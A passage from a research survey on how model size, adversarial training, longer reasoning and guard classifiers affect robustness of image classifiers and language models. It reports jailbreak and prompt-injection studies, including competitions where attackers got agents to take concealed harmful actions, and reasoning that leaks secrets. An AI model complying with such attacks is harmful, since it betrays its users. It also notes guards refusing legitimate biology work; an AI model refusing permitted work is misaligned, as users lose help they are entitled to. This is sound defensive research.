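In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained robust ImageNet classifiers on more than a billion extra images from the web. These images have captions instead of class labels, so they used the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. They trained the image network to produce a matching list even when the image was under attack.

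To save compute, they did most of the training on shrunken images with attacks of only one or two steps, then finished with a short stage on larger images with three-step attacks. They estimate that training on full-size images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

Their largest network, with a billion parameters, reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% at the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best, and took about 12 times as much compute. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 83.9% compared with 78.9%. The network had trained only against changes to every pixel, but it also reached a robust accuracy of 70.4% against attacks that limit the overall length of the change.

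Wang and colleagues also compared two smaller transformers, which they call Large and Huge, under a 20-step attack:

| Training images | Robust accuracy, Large | Robust accuracy, Huge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| About 14 million | 58.3% | 60.5% |
| About 400 million | 62.2% | not tested |
| About 1.3 billion | not tested | 68.2% |

The larger network used more than three times as much compute as the smaller one but gained only 0.2 points with 1.3 million images, compared with 2.2 points with ten times as many. Training also lasted longer in the lower rows, but even with training time held fixed, the Large network's robust accuracy was 1.4 points higher with 14 million images than with 1.3 million. With the full billion images, replacing the Huge network with the billion-parameter one added 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

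### The records in late 2026

The 75.0% that Wu, Song and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 is still among the best results for a network that always gives the same answer to the same image. The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bunzel ranks a modified network of the same design first, at 75.3%, but its score fell to 73.1% under a different attack. A network that makes random choices reached 76.6% in September 2026, but that result isn't directly comparable.

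The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet is 71.0%, from Wang and colleagues. RobustBench doesn't list this result, so Bunzel gives 62.1% as the highest figure. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and robust accuracy on it is much lower. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 44.1%, and the September 2026 network reached 50.4%.

### Corruptions are easier than worst-case attacks

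Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect of model size in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after a change, fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images.

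The rate is an average over six kinds of change, including random noise, blur, coloured geometric masks and artistic versions of the same object. None of these changes is chosen to do the most damage to a particular model, so the figures don't measure robustness in this report's sense. Ordinary networks can do fairly well on such tests and still fail almost completely against a real attacker. For example, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Raghunathan and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 0.8%.

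The comparison between size and data is also unreliable, because the larger models in the study tended to have more training images (the correlation is 0.59). The images varied in quality too. The model with the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did no better.

### Is size the limiting factor?

Model size seems to be only one of several limits on robustness to worst-case attacks, and not the most important one. Li and colleagues conjectured that practical networks are too small to be robust on new images. But training a WideResNet on better images for longer raised its robust accuracy from 63.7% to 70.7% without adding parameters.

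The scaling curves hardly test the law of robustness, which concerns networks that memorise noise in their training labels. In the runs behind the formula, each network trained on almost every image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise them. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had about 1.2 parameters per distinct training image, whereas memorising the labels smoothly would take about d per image. It became fairly robust anyway, presumably by learning patterns that also hold for new images. The billion-parameter ImageNet network is also small by this standard, at a tenth of the lower end of Bubeck and Sellke's range for that dataset.

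Networks with a Lipschitz constant fixed at 1 come closer to the law's conditions because they have to be smooth everywhere. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that more training images make these networks more robust, but that the gains eventually shrink if the network stays the same size. We would expect this if smooth networks need more parameters to fit more data, but the paper also suggests that the lower quality of synthetic images may partly explain the shrinking gains.

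Bartoldson and colleagues found that network size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate, which they note is also what Hoffmann and others found for language models trained without attacks. So the curves don't show that a robust network needs a growing multiple of the parameters an ordinary one needs. The multiple does seem to grow for training compute, since each further point of robust accuracy takes more compute than the last. By the main formula, getting from 74% to 80% with good synthetic images would take about 7,000 times the compute of the best WideResNet.

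## Are larger language models harder to attack?

Larger language models aren't reliably harder to attack. They resist attacks better on some tasks but not on others, and adversarial training is more effective on them. Among deployed systems, how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is.

### From pixels to tokens

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but can only change text by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens, so attacks on text have to search through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different strings of ten tokens, so neither the attacker nor the developer can try them all.

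Text has no agreed attack radius, so researchers who need a fixed set of attacks often allow the attacker only to add a short string to the prompt. The string is usually gibberish, so it doesn't change the correct answer, much as an invisible change to an image leaves its correct label the same. But this set leaves out rewordings and most other things real attackers write.

Finally, the attacker is often trying to elicit a behaviour rather than a wrong label. A chatbot fails if it helps with something it should refuse. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer counts as help, and that model makes mistakes.

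### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems by turning language models into classifiers. They used ten sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

The six classification tasks were to recognise spam, judge whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of examples that a model handled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The main attack, GCG, needs access to the model's weights and adds ten tokens to the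 prompt.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat harder to attack on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

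Giving the attacker more compute has a more predictable effect than giving the model more parameters. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of a successful attack grow roughly as the attacker's compute raised to a power a. If a is 1, ten times as much compute raises the odds tenfold, which takes a success rate of 1% to about 9%. A robust model has a small a, meaning that extra compute helps the attacker little.

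An appendix to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* estimates how a changes when a Pythia model has ten times as many parameters:

| Task | Change in a | Variation in a that size explains |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.42 | 78% |
| More helpful conversation | −0.33 | 80% |
| More harmless conversation | −0.24 | 18% |
| Spam | −0.08 | 9% |
| Matching passwords | −0.02 | 0% |
| Word lengths | +0.07 | 2% |

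A change of −0.42 means that a tenfold increase in the attacker's effort multiplies the odds of a successful attack by a factor 2.6 times smaller than it would against a model a tenth of the size. Only the first two tasks show a clear trend.

On the refusal task, larger models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because the Qwen2.5 chat models, unlike the classifiers, had already gone through safety training.

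### Adversarial training works better on larger models

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attack. In each round, they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

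Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers nearly always lose some. This may be because the tasks were easier, since even the smallest model identified spam with 98% accuracy before any attack.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach the same robustness. They still needed more compute overall, because every operation takes more compute on a larger model. The training schedule may partly explain why they needed fewer rounds. The attacks grew stronger from the first round to the last, and the largest models had only five rounds while the smallest had 60. By the fifth round, the largest models were training against attacks of 64 steps and the smallest against attacks of about 13.

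Size also helped when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained models against attack strings at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the string a little earlier. The larger models kept most of their robustness, while some smaller ones stopped improving. When the string came at the start of the prompt, no model was reliably robust. So training against one set of attacks may not protect against another, even with a large model.

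### The attacker's bill and the defender's

Howe and colleagues plotted how much compute an attacker needs per example for a 2% success rate as the developer uses more compute on adversarial training. Each model size has its own line. Both axes are logarithmic, so a line's slope gives the percentage by which the compute the attacker needs rises when the developer uses 1% more.

If the slope is 1, doubling the developer's spending doubles the attacker's cost. If it is below 1, the attacker's cost less than doubles, so when both sides double their spending, the attacker succeeds more often. Howe and colleagues report a slope below 1 for every model size they studied. They give no exact values, so the following example uses assumed slopes.

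Suppose a developer spends $10,000 on adversarial training, and an attack with a 2% success rate then costs $1 per example. An attacker has to try about 50 examples for each success, at a total cost of $50. The table shows what the developer must spend to make the attack more expensive:

| Attacker's cost per example | Developer's bill, slope 1 | Developer's bill, slope 0.8 | Developer's bill, slope 0.5 |
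|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $10 | $100,000 | $180,000 | $1 million |
| $100 | $1 million | $3.2 million | $100 million |

A developer can tolerate a slope of 0.8, but at 0.5 further training soon becomes unaffordable. Howe and colleagues also found that the slope is worse for the developer when the attack differs from the one used in training.

If we measure the compute used for attack and for defence as shares of the compute used to pretrain the model (its initial training on general text), the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left. This means that the same share of compute used for adversarial training protects a larger model better. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

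The forecast is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the spam comparison had 6.7 billion parameters. But it also sets a very strict standard for the defender to win, because the plot compares the compute used for all of adversarial training with the compute needed to attack one example. The developer trains once, while attackers spend compute on every example, so in the table's first row, attacking 10,000 examples takes as much compute as the training did. Defence can therefore be worthwhile long before the lines cross, unless attackers can reuse one successful attack many times.

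A year earlier, Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the paper, gave a different account in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024). Gleave said that the compute an attacker needs grows in proportion to the compute the developer uses, which would be a slope of 1. But Gleave also said that developers have to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers, and that this balance changes little with model size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

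Howe and colleagues' adversarial training on spam classification took roughly 0.01% to 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Even 0.001% was enough to cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%, when the attack used a tenth of that compute on each example. Adversarial training adds a far larger share to the compute for an image classifier, which usually faces attacks throughout its training, while these language models faced them only in a short final stage. The spam results cover only one narrow task and one kind of attack, however, and a chatbot has to resist many kinds on every topic.

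Howe and colleagues note that finding attacked examples with less compute could move the slopes in the developer's favour. Developers of leading models also use other defences, such as guard classifiers that screen inputs and outputs.

### Two public competitions

People have attacked deployed systems, which are much larger than Howe and colleagues' classifiers, in public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The models worked as agents, able to take actions such as editing code or operating a website, and the attacker controlled part of something the agent read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without showing any sign of it in its final answer to the user.

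Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack.

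Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the correlation was only −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between models. If capability and robustness were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the correlation would have to be around 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The competition's results are therefore consistent with a moderate link between capability and robustness, or with no link at all.

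This pattern has large exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The pattern is clearer within one developer's models. Attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three.

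Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, which has 235 billion parameters. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none that had succeeded against the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

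*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similarly weak link in a 2025 competition, where almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Participants got every model to break every rule they were asked to target. The average success rate was 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material and 5.7% for direct messages to the agent. These rates can't be compared with those of the 2026 competition, which counted single attempts instead of sessions and had different scenarios.

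The 2025 competition also allowed a rare comparison between models of very different sizes from one developer, OpenAI. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but it wasn't correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates. Longer reasoning before answering didn't consistently improve robustness either.

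### Newer models

Developers publish the results of their own attack tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), attackers who adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tests in June 2026, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, released at the same time, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran both competitions.

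Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that the model did as well as Claude Opus 5, or nearly so, or better on every prompt-injection test it included. But Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. When tested as an agent without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

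The success rate of attacks on a single model can vary more between settings than the average rate varies between models. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

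If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that the model is easy to attack in some scenarios and very hard to attack in others. An average over single attempts does not show this difference, which matters because a real attacker can look for the easy scenarios.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate size

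None of these results shows what would happen if a developer made a model larger and changed nothing else. Developers rarely publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so researchers use test scores as a substitute for size. But better data or longer training can raise a model's score without making it larger.

Models from different developers also differ in their safety training. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe affect its robustness more than its raw capability does. Even comparisons within a family mix several causes, since a developer may improve safety training while enlarging the model. In the 2026 competition, the three Claude models differed in reasoning as well as size, because Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned before answering while Sonnet and Opus didn't.

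Attackers' efforts also varied. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people contributed many of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding the models' names, and found no clear link between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it.

Pythia is a better test of size because every model in the family had the same design and was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. But size had no consistent effect on the Pythia models' robustness without adversarial training, and the models tested were classifiers far smaller than today's chatbots.

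### Counting the attacker's compute

A success rate doesn't measure how much compute an attack took. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring robustness by the number of arithmetic operations an attacker needs. They add up the operations used by the model under attack, any other model that helps the attacker, and a judge that checks each answer. They plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average compute used per request. One summary of this curve is the compute at which half the requests have succeeded.

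They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per request. The costs in the table are in trillions of operations, and the percentages are the share of requests that succeeded within ten steps:

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which uses the model's weights | 20 (99%) | 174 (81%) | 400 (73%) |
| Rewriting by another language model | 16 (99%) | 34 (97%) | 39 (97%) |
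| Ready-made templates | 8 (99%) | 13 (98%) | 23 (94%) |

GCG attacks needed 20 times as many resources against the largest model as against the smallest, while template attacks needed only 2.8 times as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against resource-intensive attacks and little against those that need few resources.

Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the size of the model under attack. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each operation on it takes about 15 times as much compute. The attacker needed only slightly more steps. This agrees with Howe and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took similar numbers of steps to attack. For templates, by the paper's formula, most of the compute goes to the judge, which is the same size whichever model is under attack, so the total rises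 mainly when the attacker needs more tries.

Even GCG, the slower attack, takes little computing time. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran it on all 200 requests in between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card, or at most about three minutes per request. The templates took at most about 18 seconds per request. A 20-fold increase would discourage an attacker only if the attack took much more computing time to begin with.

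Safety training can also make a model harder to attack with one method but easier with another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training raised the compute needed for the template attack from 21 trillion operations to 25 trillion, but it also raised GCG's success rate from 36% to 67%. They think the safety training covered attacks written in ordinary language but not the strings that GCG produces. The compute needed for the template attack on the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

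The study included no model with more than 8 billion parameters and no attack that adapted to a defence, and its judge could make mistakes. It also calculated the compute for each attack as if the attacker ran the target model throughout, which isn't always necessary. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and then used them on Qwen3-8B, which has 16 times as many parameters, the attacks succeeded on 15% of the requests. More compute didn't raise that rate much, but most of the attacker's compute went to running the small model.

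## Can robustness be bought without a larger model?

Developers can make a language model more robust without adding parameters. One way is to let it reason for longer before it answers, which helps against prompt injection but hardly at all against requests for harmful information. Another is to add a guard classifier, which screens the model's conversations and blocks harmful ones. Guards stop most attacks in the few subjects they cover, and a recent one adds only about 1% to the compute for each answer.

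### Longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini become harder to attack when allowed to write out more intermediate steps before answering. They gave the models no adversarial training for the tasks.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer. The attack success rate, meaning the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal, rose with the attacker's effort. But for any fixed effort, it fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

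Some of these curves rose before they fell, because a model that reasoned very little couldn't do what the attacker wanted. To give seven times the correct answer, it had to solve the problem and then multiply the result.

The results were similar when the model had to answer questions using a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

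Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, so the success rate per attempt fell from about 9% to about 4%. The three levels in between all took about 16 attempts, and each average comes from only about 20 successes, so the exact relationship between reasoning level and attempts needed is uncertain. When Zaremba and colleagues reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

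Longer reasoning didn't help with ambiguous requests. When an automated attacker sought harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Much of this information also has legitimate uses, so it was often unclear whether the model had broken its rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, since more time to think helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't clarify a vague one.

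Very long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on answers with a typical amount. In these cases the model seemed stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers can also sometimes make a model reason less, which worked much better against o1-mini than o1-preview. In the 2025 public competition on AI agents, longer reasoning didn't consistently make models more robust.

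Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, whereas adversarial training is mostly a one-off cost. But longer reasoning also makes models better at ordinary tasks, so the developer may want it anyway. Only the reasoning beyond what those tasks justify is a safety tax. The developer can also limit the extra reasoning to situations where a mistake would be especially harmful.

### When attackers can read the reasoning

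OpenAI hid the o1 models' reasoning from users, but other developers show it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens, making a model answer at once if it reached the budget and prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

Robustness was measured as the share of attacks that the model resisted, judged first by the final answer alone and then by the reasoning alone. The table shows examples of how robustness changed as the budget grew. In prompt extraction, the attacker tries to obtain a secret that the developer put in the model's instructions.

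| Attack | Robustness of the final answer | Robustness of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: from about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: a fall of about 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: steady at about 70% | Several models: a fall of 20% to 40% |

The final answers became more robust to prompt injection mainly because the prompts told the models which text to ignore, and longer reasoning helped them follow that instruction. On harmful requests, longer reasoning made the final answers no more robust, as Zaremba and colleagues had also found.

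The reasoning itself becomes less robust because each extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. If that chance is at least q for every token, the chance that it happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

$$1-(1-q)^L$$

If q is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions are just as useful there as in the answer. But in a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does. A model that wrote out the attacker's instruction while deciding to ignore it could fail this test without doing any harm. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the drop on prompt injection less of a concern in practice.

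Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models can use tools, such as a search engine, while they are still reasoning, so a bad step can have consequences before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this, and one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning, as participants in a public competition did from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

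### Does reasoning help a model that isn't robust?

Longer reasoning helped much less when attackers altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that such attacks succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. They suggest that reasoning helps more when attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. A model can't reason its way to the right answer if it can't make sense of the altered image, so reasoning should help most when adversarial training has already made the model fairly robust.

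McDonald and colleagues tested this on three models of the same type that accept both images and text. The models classified 200 altered photographs by choosing from 30 labels, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 500 tokens.

| Adversarial training | Attacked images, no reasoning | Attacked images, with reasoning | Clean images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 82.0% |
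| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 72.5% |

Reasoning added 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training and 11.0 points for the most robust one. Only the gains of the two adversarially trained models were statistically significant at the 1% level McDonald and colleagues chose. At the more usual 5% level, the gain of the model without adversarial training would be significant too (p = 0.042). The largest and smallest gains also differ by only nine photographs, so this experiment is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

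A second experiment supports the claim better. The attacker had the model's weights and could change each pixel by up to 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. McDonald and colleagues added a correct description of the image to the prompt, told the model to trust it, and repeated the description up to five times. This raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training. However, the extra compute went into reading a longer prompt, so the experiment doesn't test reasoning directly.

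Another test used a larger model trained to reason at length with OpenAI-style reinforcement learning. Thousands of reasoning tokens made it significantly more robust only after adversarial training of the part that processes images. Size alone didn't have the same effect as this training. In a 90-billion-parameter model without the training, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

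So for images, longer reasoning seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it. A developer who needs both still has the expense of adversarial training and may lose accuracy on clean images, as the last column of the table shows.

### Anthropic's first guard classifiers

Guard classifiers are most useful against harmful requests, where longer reasoning helps least. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

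The developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

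The guard is mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues explain why with a simple model of a project that succeeds only if every step does. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% with half the detail. From their most successful tester's results, they estimate that the guard allows full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then 77%, so the chance of completing ten steps falls from about 60% to about 7%. The model probably overstates the benefit, because it treats the steps as independent and leaves out attackers' ability to ask again after a mistake.

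Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with about 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

An improved version, built to block chemical weapons content, had much lower overhead. On automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute for each answer by 23.7%. The participants in the human testing attacked the prototype, so these figures don't show that a guard with such low overhead would have withstood their attacks.

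Most of the 23.7% overhead comes from processing input. An average conversation contained about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, and the guards had to process all of them again with a smaller model. Refusals rose by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

Capacity also matters for the classifiers that guard a model. Sharma and colleagues trained them at five sizes and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate. More training data helped too.

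### A probe on the model's own activations

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a successor that uses far less compute. It relies on a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes inside each layer while it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

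$$\Pr(\text{harmful})=\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$$

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe then needs 188,416 weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. The probe uses about 21,000 times less compute because the guarded model has already calculated the activations.

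The probe must score an exchange before it is complete, although its training labels describe whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 tokens during training to keep one odd token from causing a false alarm. They also give most weight to the places where its harm scores are highest, so that it doesn't learn to treat a harmless opening as harmful because of what comes later.

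The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on the two scores combined. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm usually only adds some compute.

If the second classifier had 4 billion parameters, checking 5.5% of traffic would take an average of 440 million operations per token, over 1,000 times as many as the probe. Nearly all of the system's computation would therefore happen in the second stage, and the amount would depend on how much traffic the probe sends there.

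Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The "exchange classifier" in the table reads each answer together with its prompt, and the "two-stage system" puts a smaller classifier in front of it. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute compared with the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
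|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier design's overhead, not of the compute for the model's answers. If the earlier overhead was still 23.7%, the new overhead would be about 0.8%. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.

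In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the version of the earlier design they tested to 0.05%. Anthropic describes a drop of 87%, but that is measured from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, which took them 30 hours. But this is too little evidence to show that the final system is more robust than the others. At the earlier design's rate, testers would be expected to find 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. The systems also guarded different Claude models, which makes them harder to compare. The evidence that the guard became cheaper to run is much stronger than the evidence that it became more robust.

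### Refusals in biology

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but refusals are spread unevenly across users. The guard may refuse a biologist's requests every day and never refuse someone who asks for recipes.

Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in 2026, is an example. At launch, its guard classifier sent almost all biology questions to an older model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because it had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. The classifier still blocked some work with both peaceful and harmful uses, including in virology and toxicology.

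A guard can therefore use less compute while inconveniencing users more. In this case, Anthropic seems to have blocked more questions at first because the model was more capable, although better rules later reversed much of that increase.

Anthropic has also begun to use the guarded model itself to detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. This takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

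That rate would be too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the total refusal rate of the January 2026 guard. But self-assessment only detects misuse, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user. Zhang and colleagues report that the assessments improve as the models do, so this protection may get better with scale without a separate detector.

### Why guards don't contradict the parameter bounds

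A guard has a much easier task than the networks in the theorems about how many parameters robustness needs, so a probe with fewer than 200,000 parameters doesn't contradict those theorems. The guard only has to answer a yes-or-no question about a few subjects. It can also label doubtful cases as harmful, which lets its developer accept more refused requests instead of adding parameters. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic is an extreme example.

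The probe also benefits from the capacity of the model it guards. A linear probe can be robust if the two classes are far enough apart in its inputs. Those inputs are activations from the guarded model, which may have billions of parameters and already largely separates harmful from harmless text. The whole system's parameter count includes the guarded model and the second classifier as well as the probe.

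The attackers were also weaker than those the theorems assume. The theorems cover every change in the attack set, including changes nobody would ever find. The testers could send prompts and see the results, but they didn't have the weights of the model or the guard. The rate of one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts reflects how hard weaknesses are to find this way, not how many exist.

The gains from longer reasoning don't contradict the bounds either. Longer reasoning uses the same parameters more often, and the law of robustness assumes that the model has memorised noise, which none of the experiments tested.

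### What guards don't protect against

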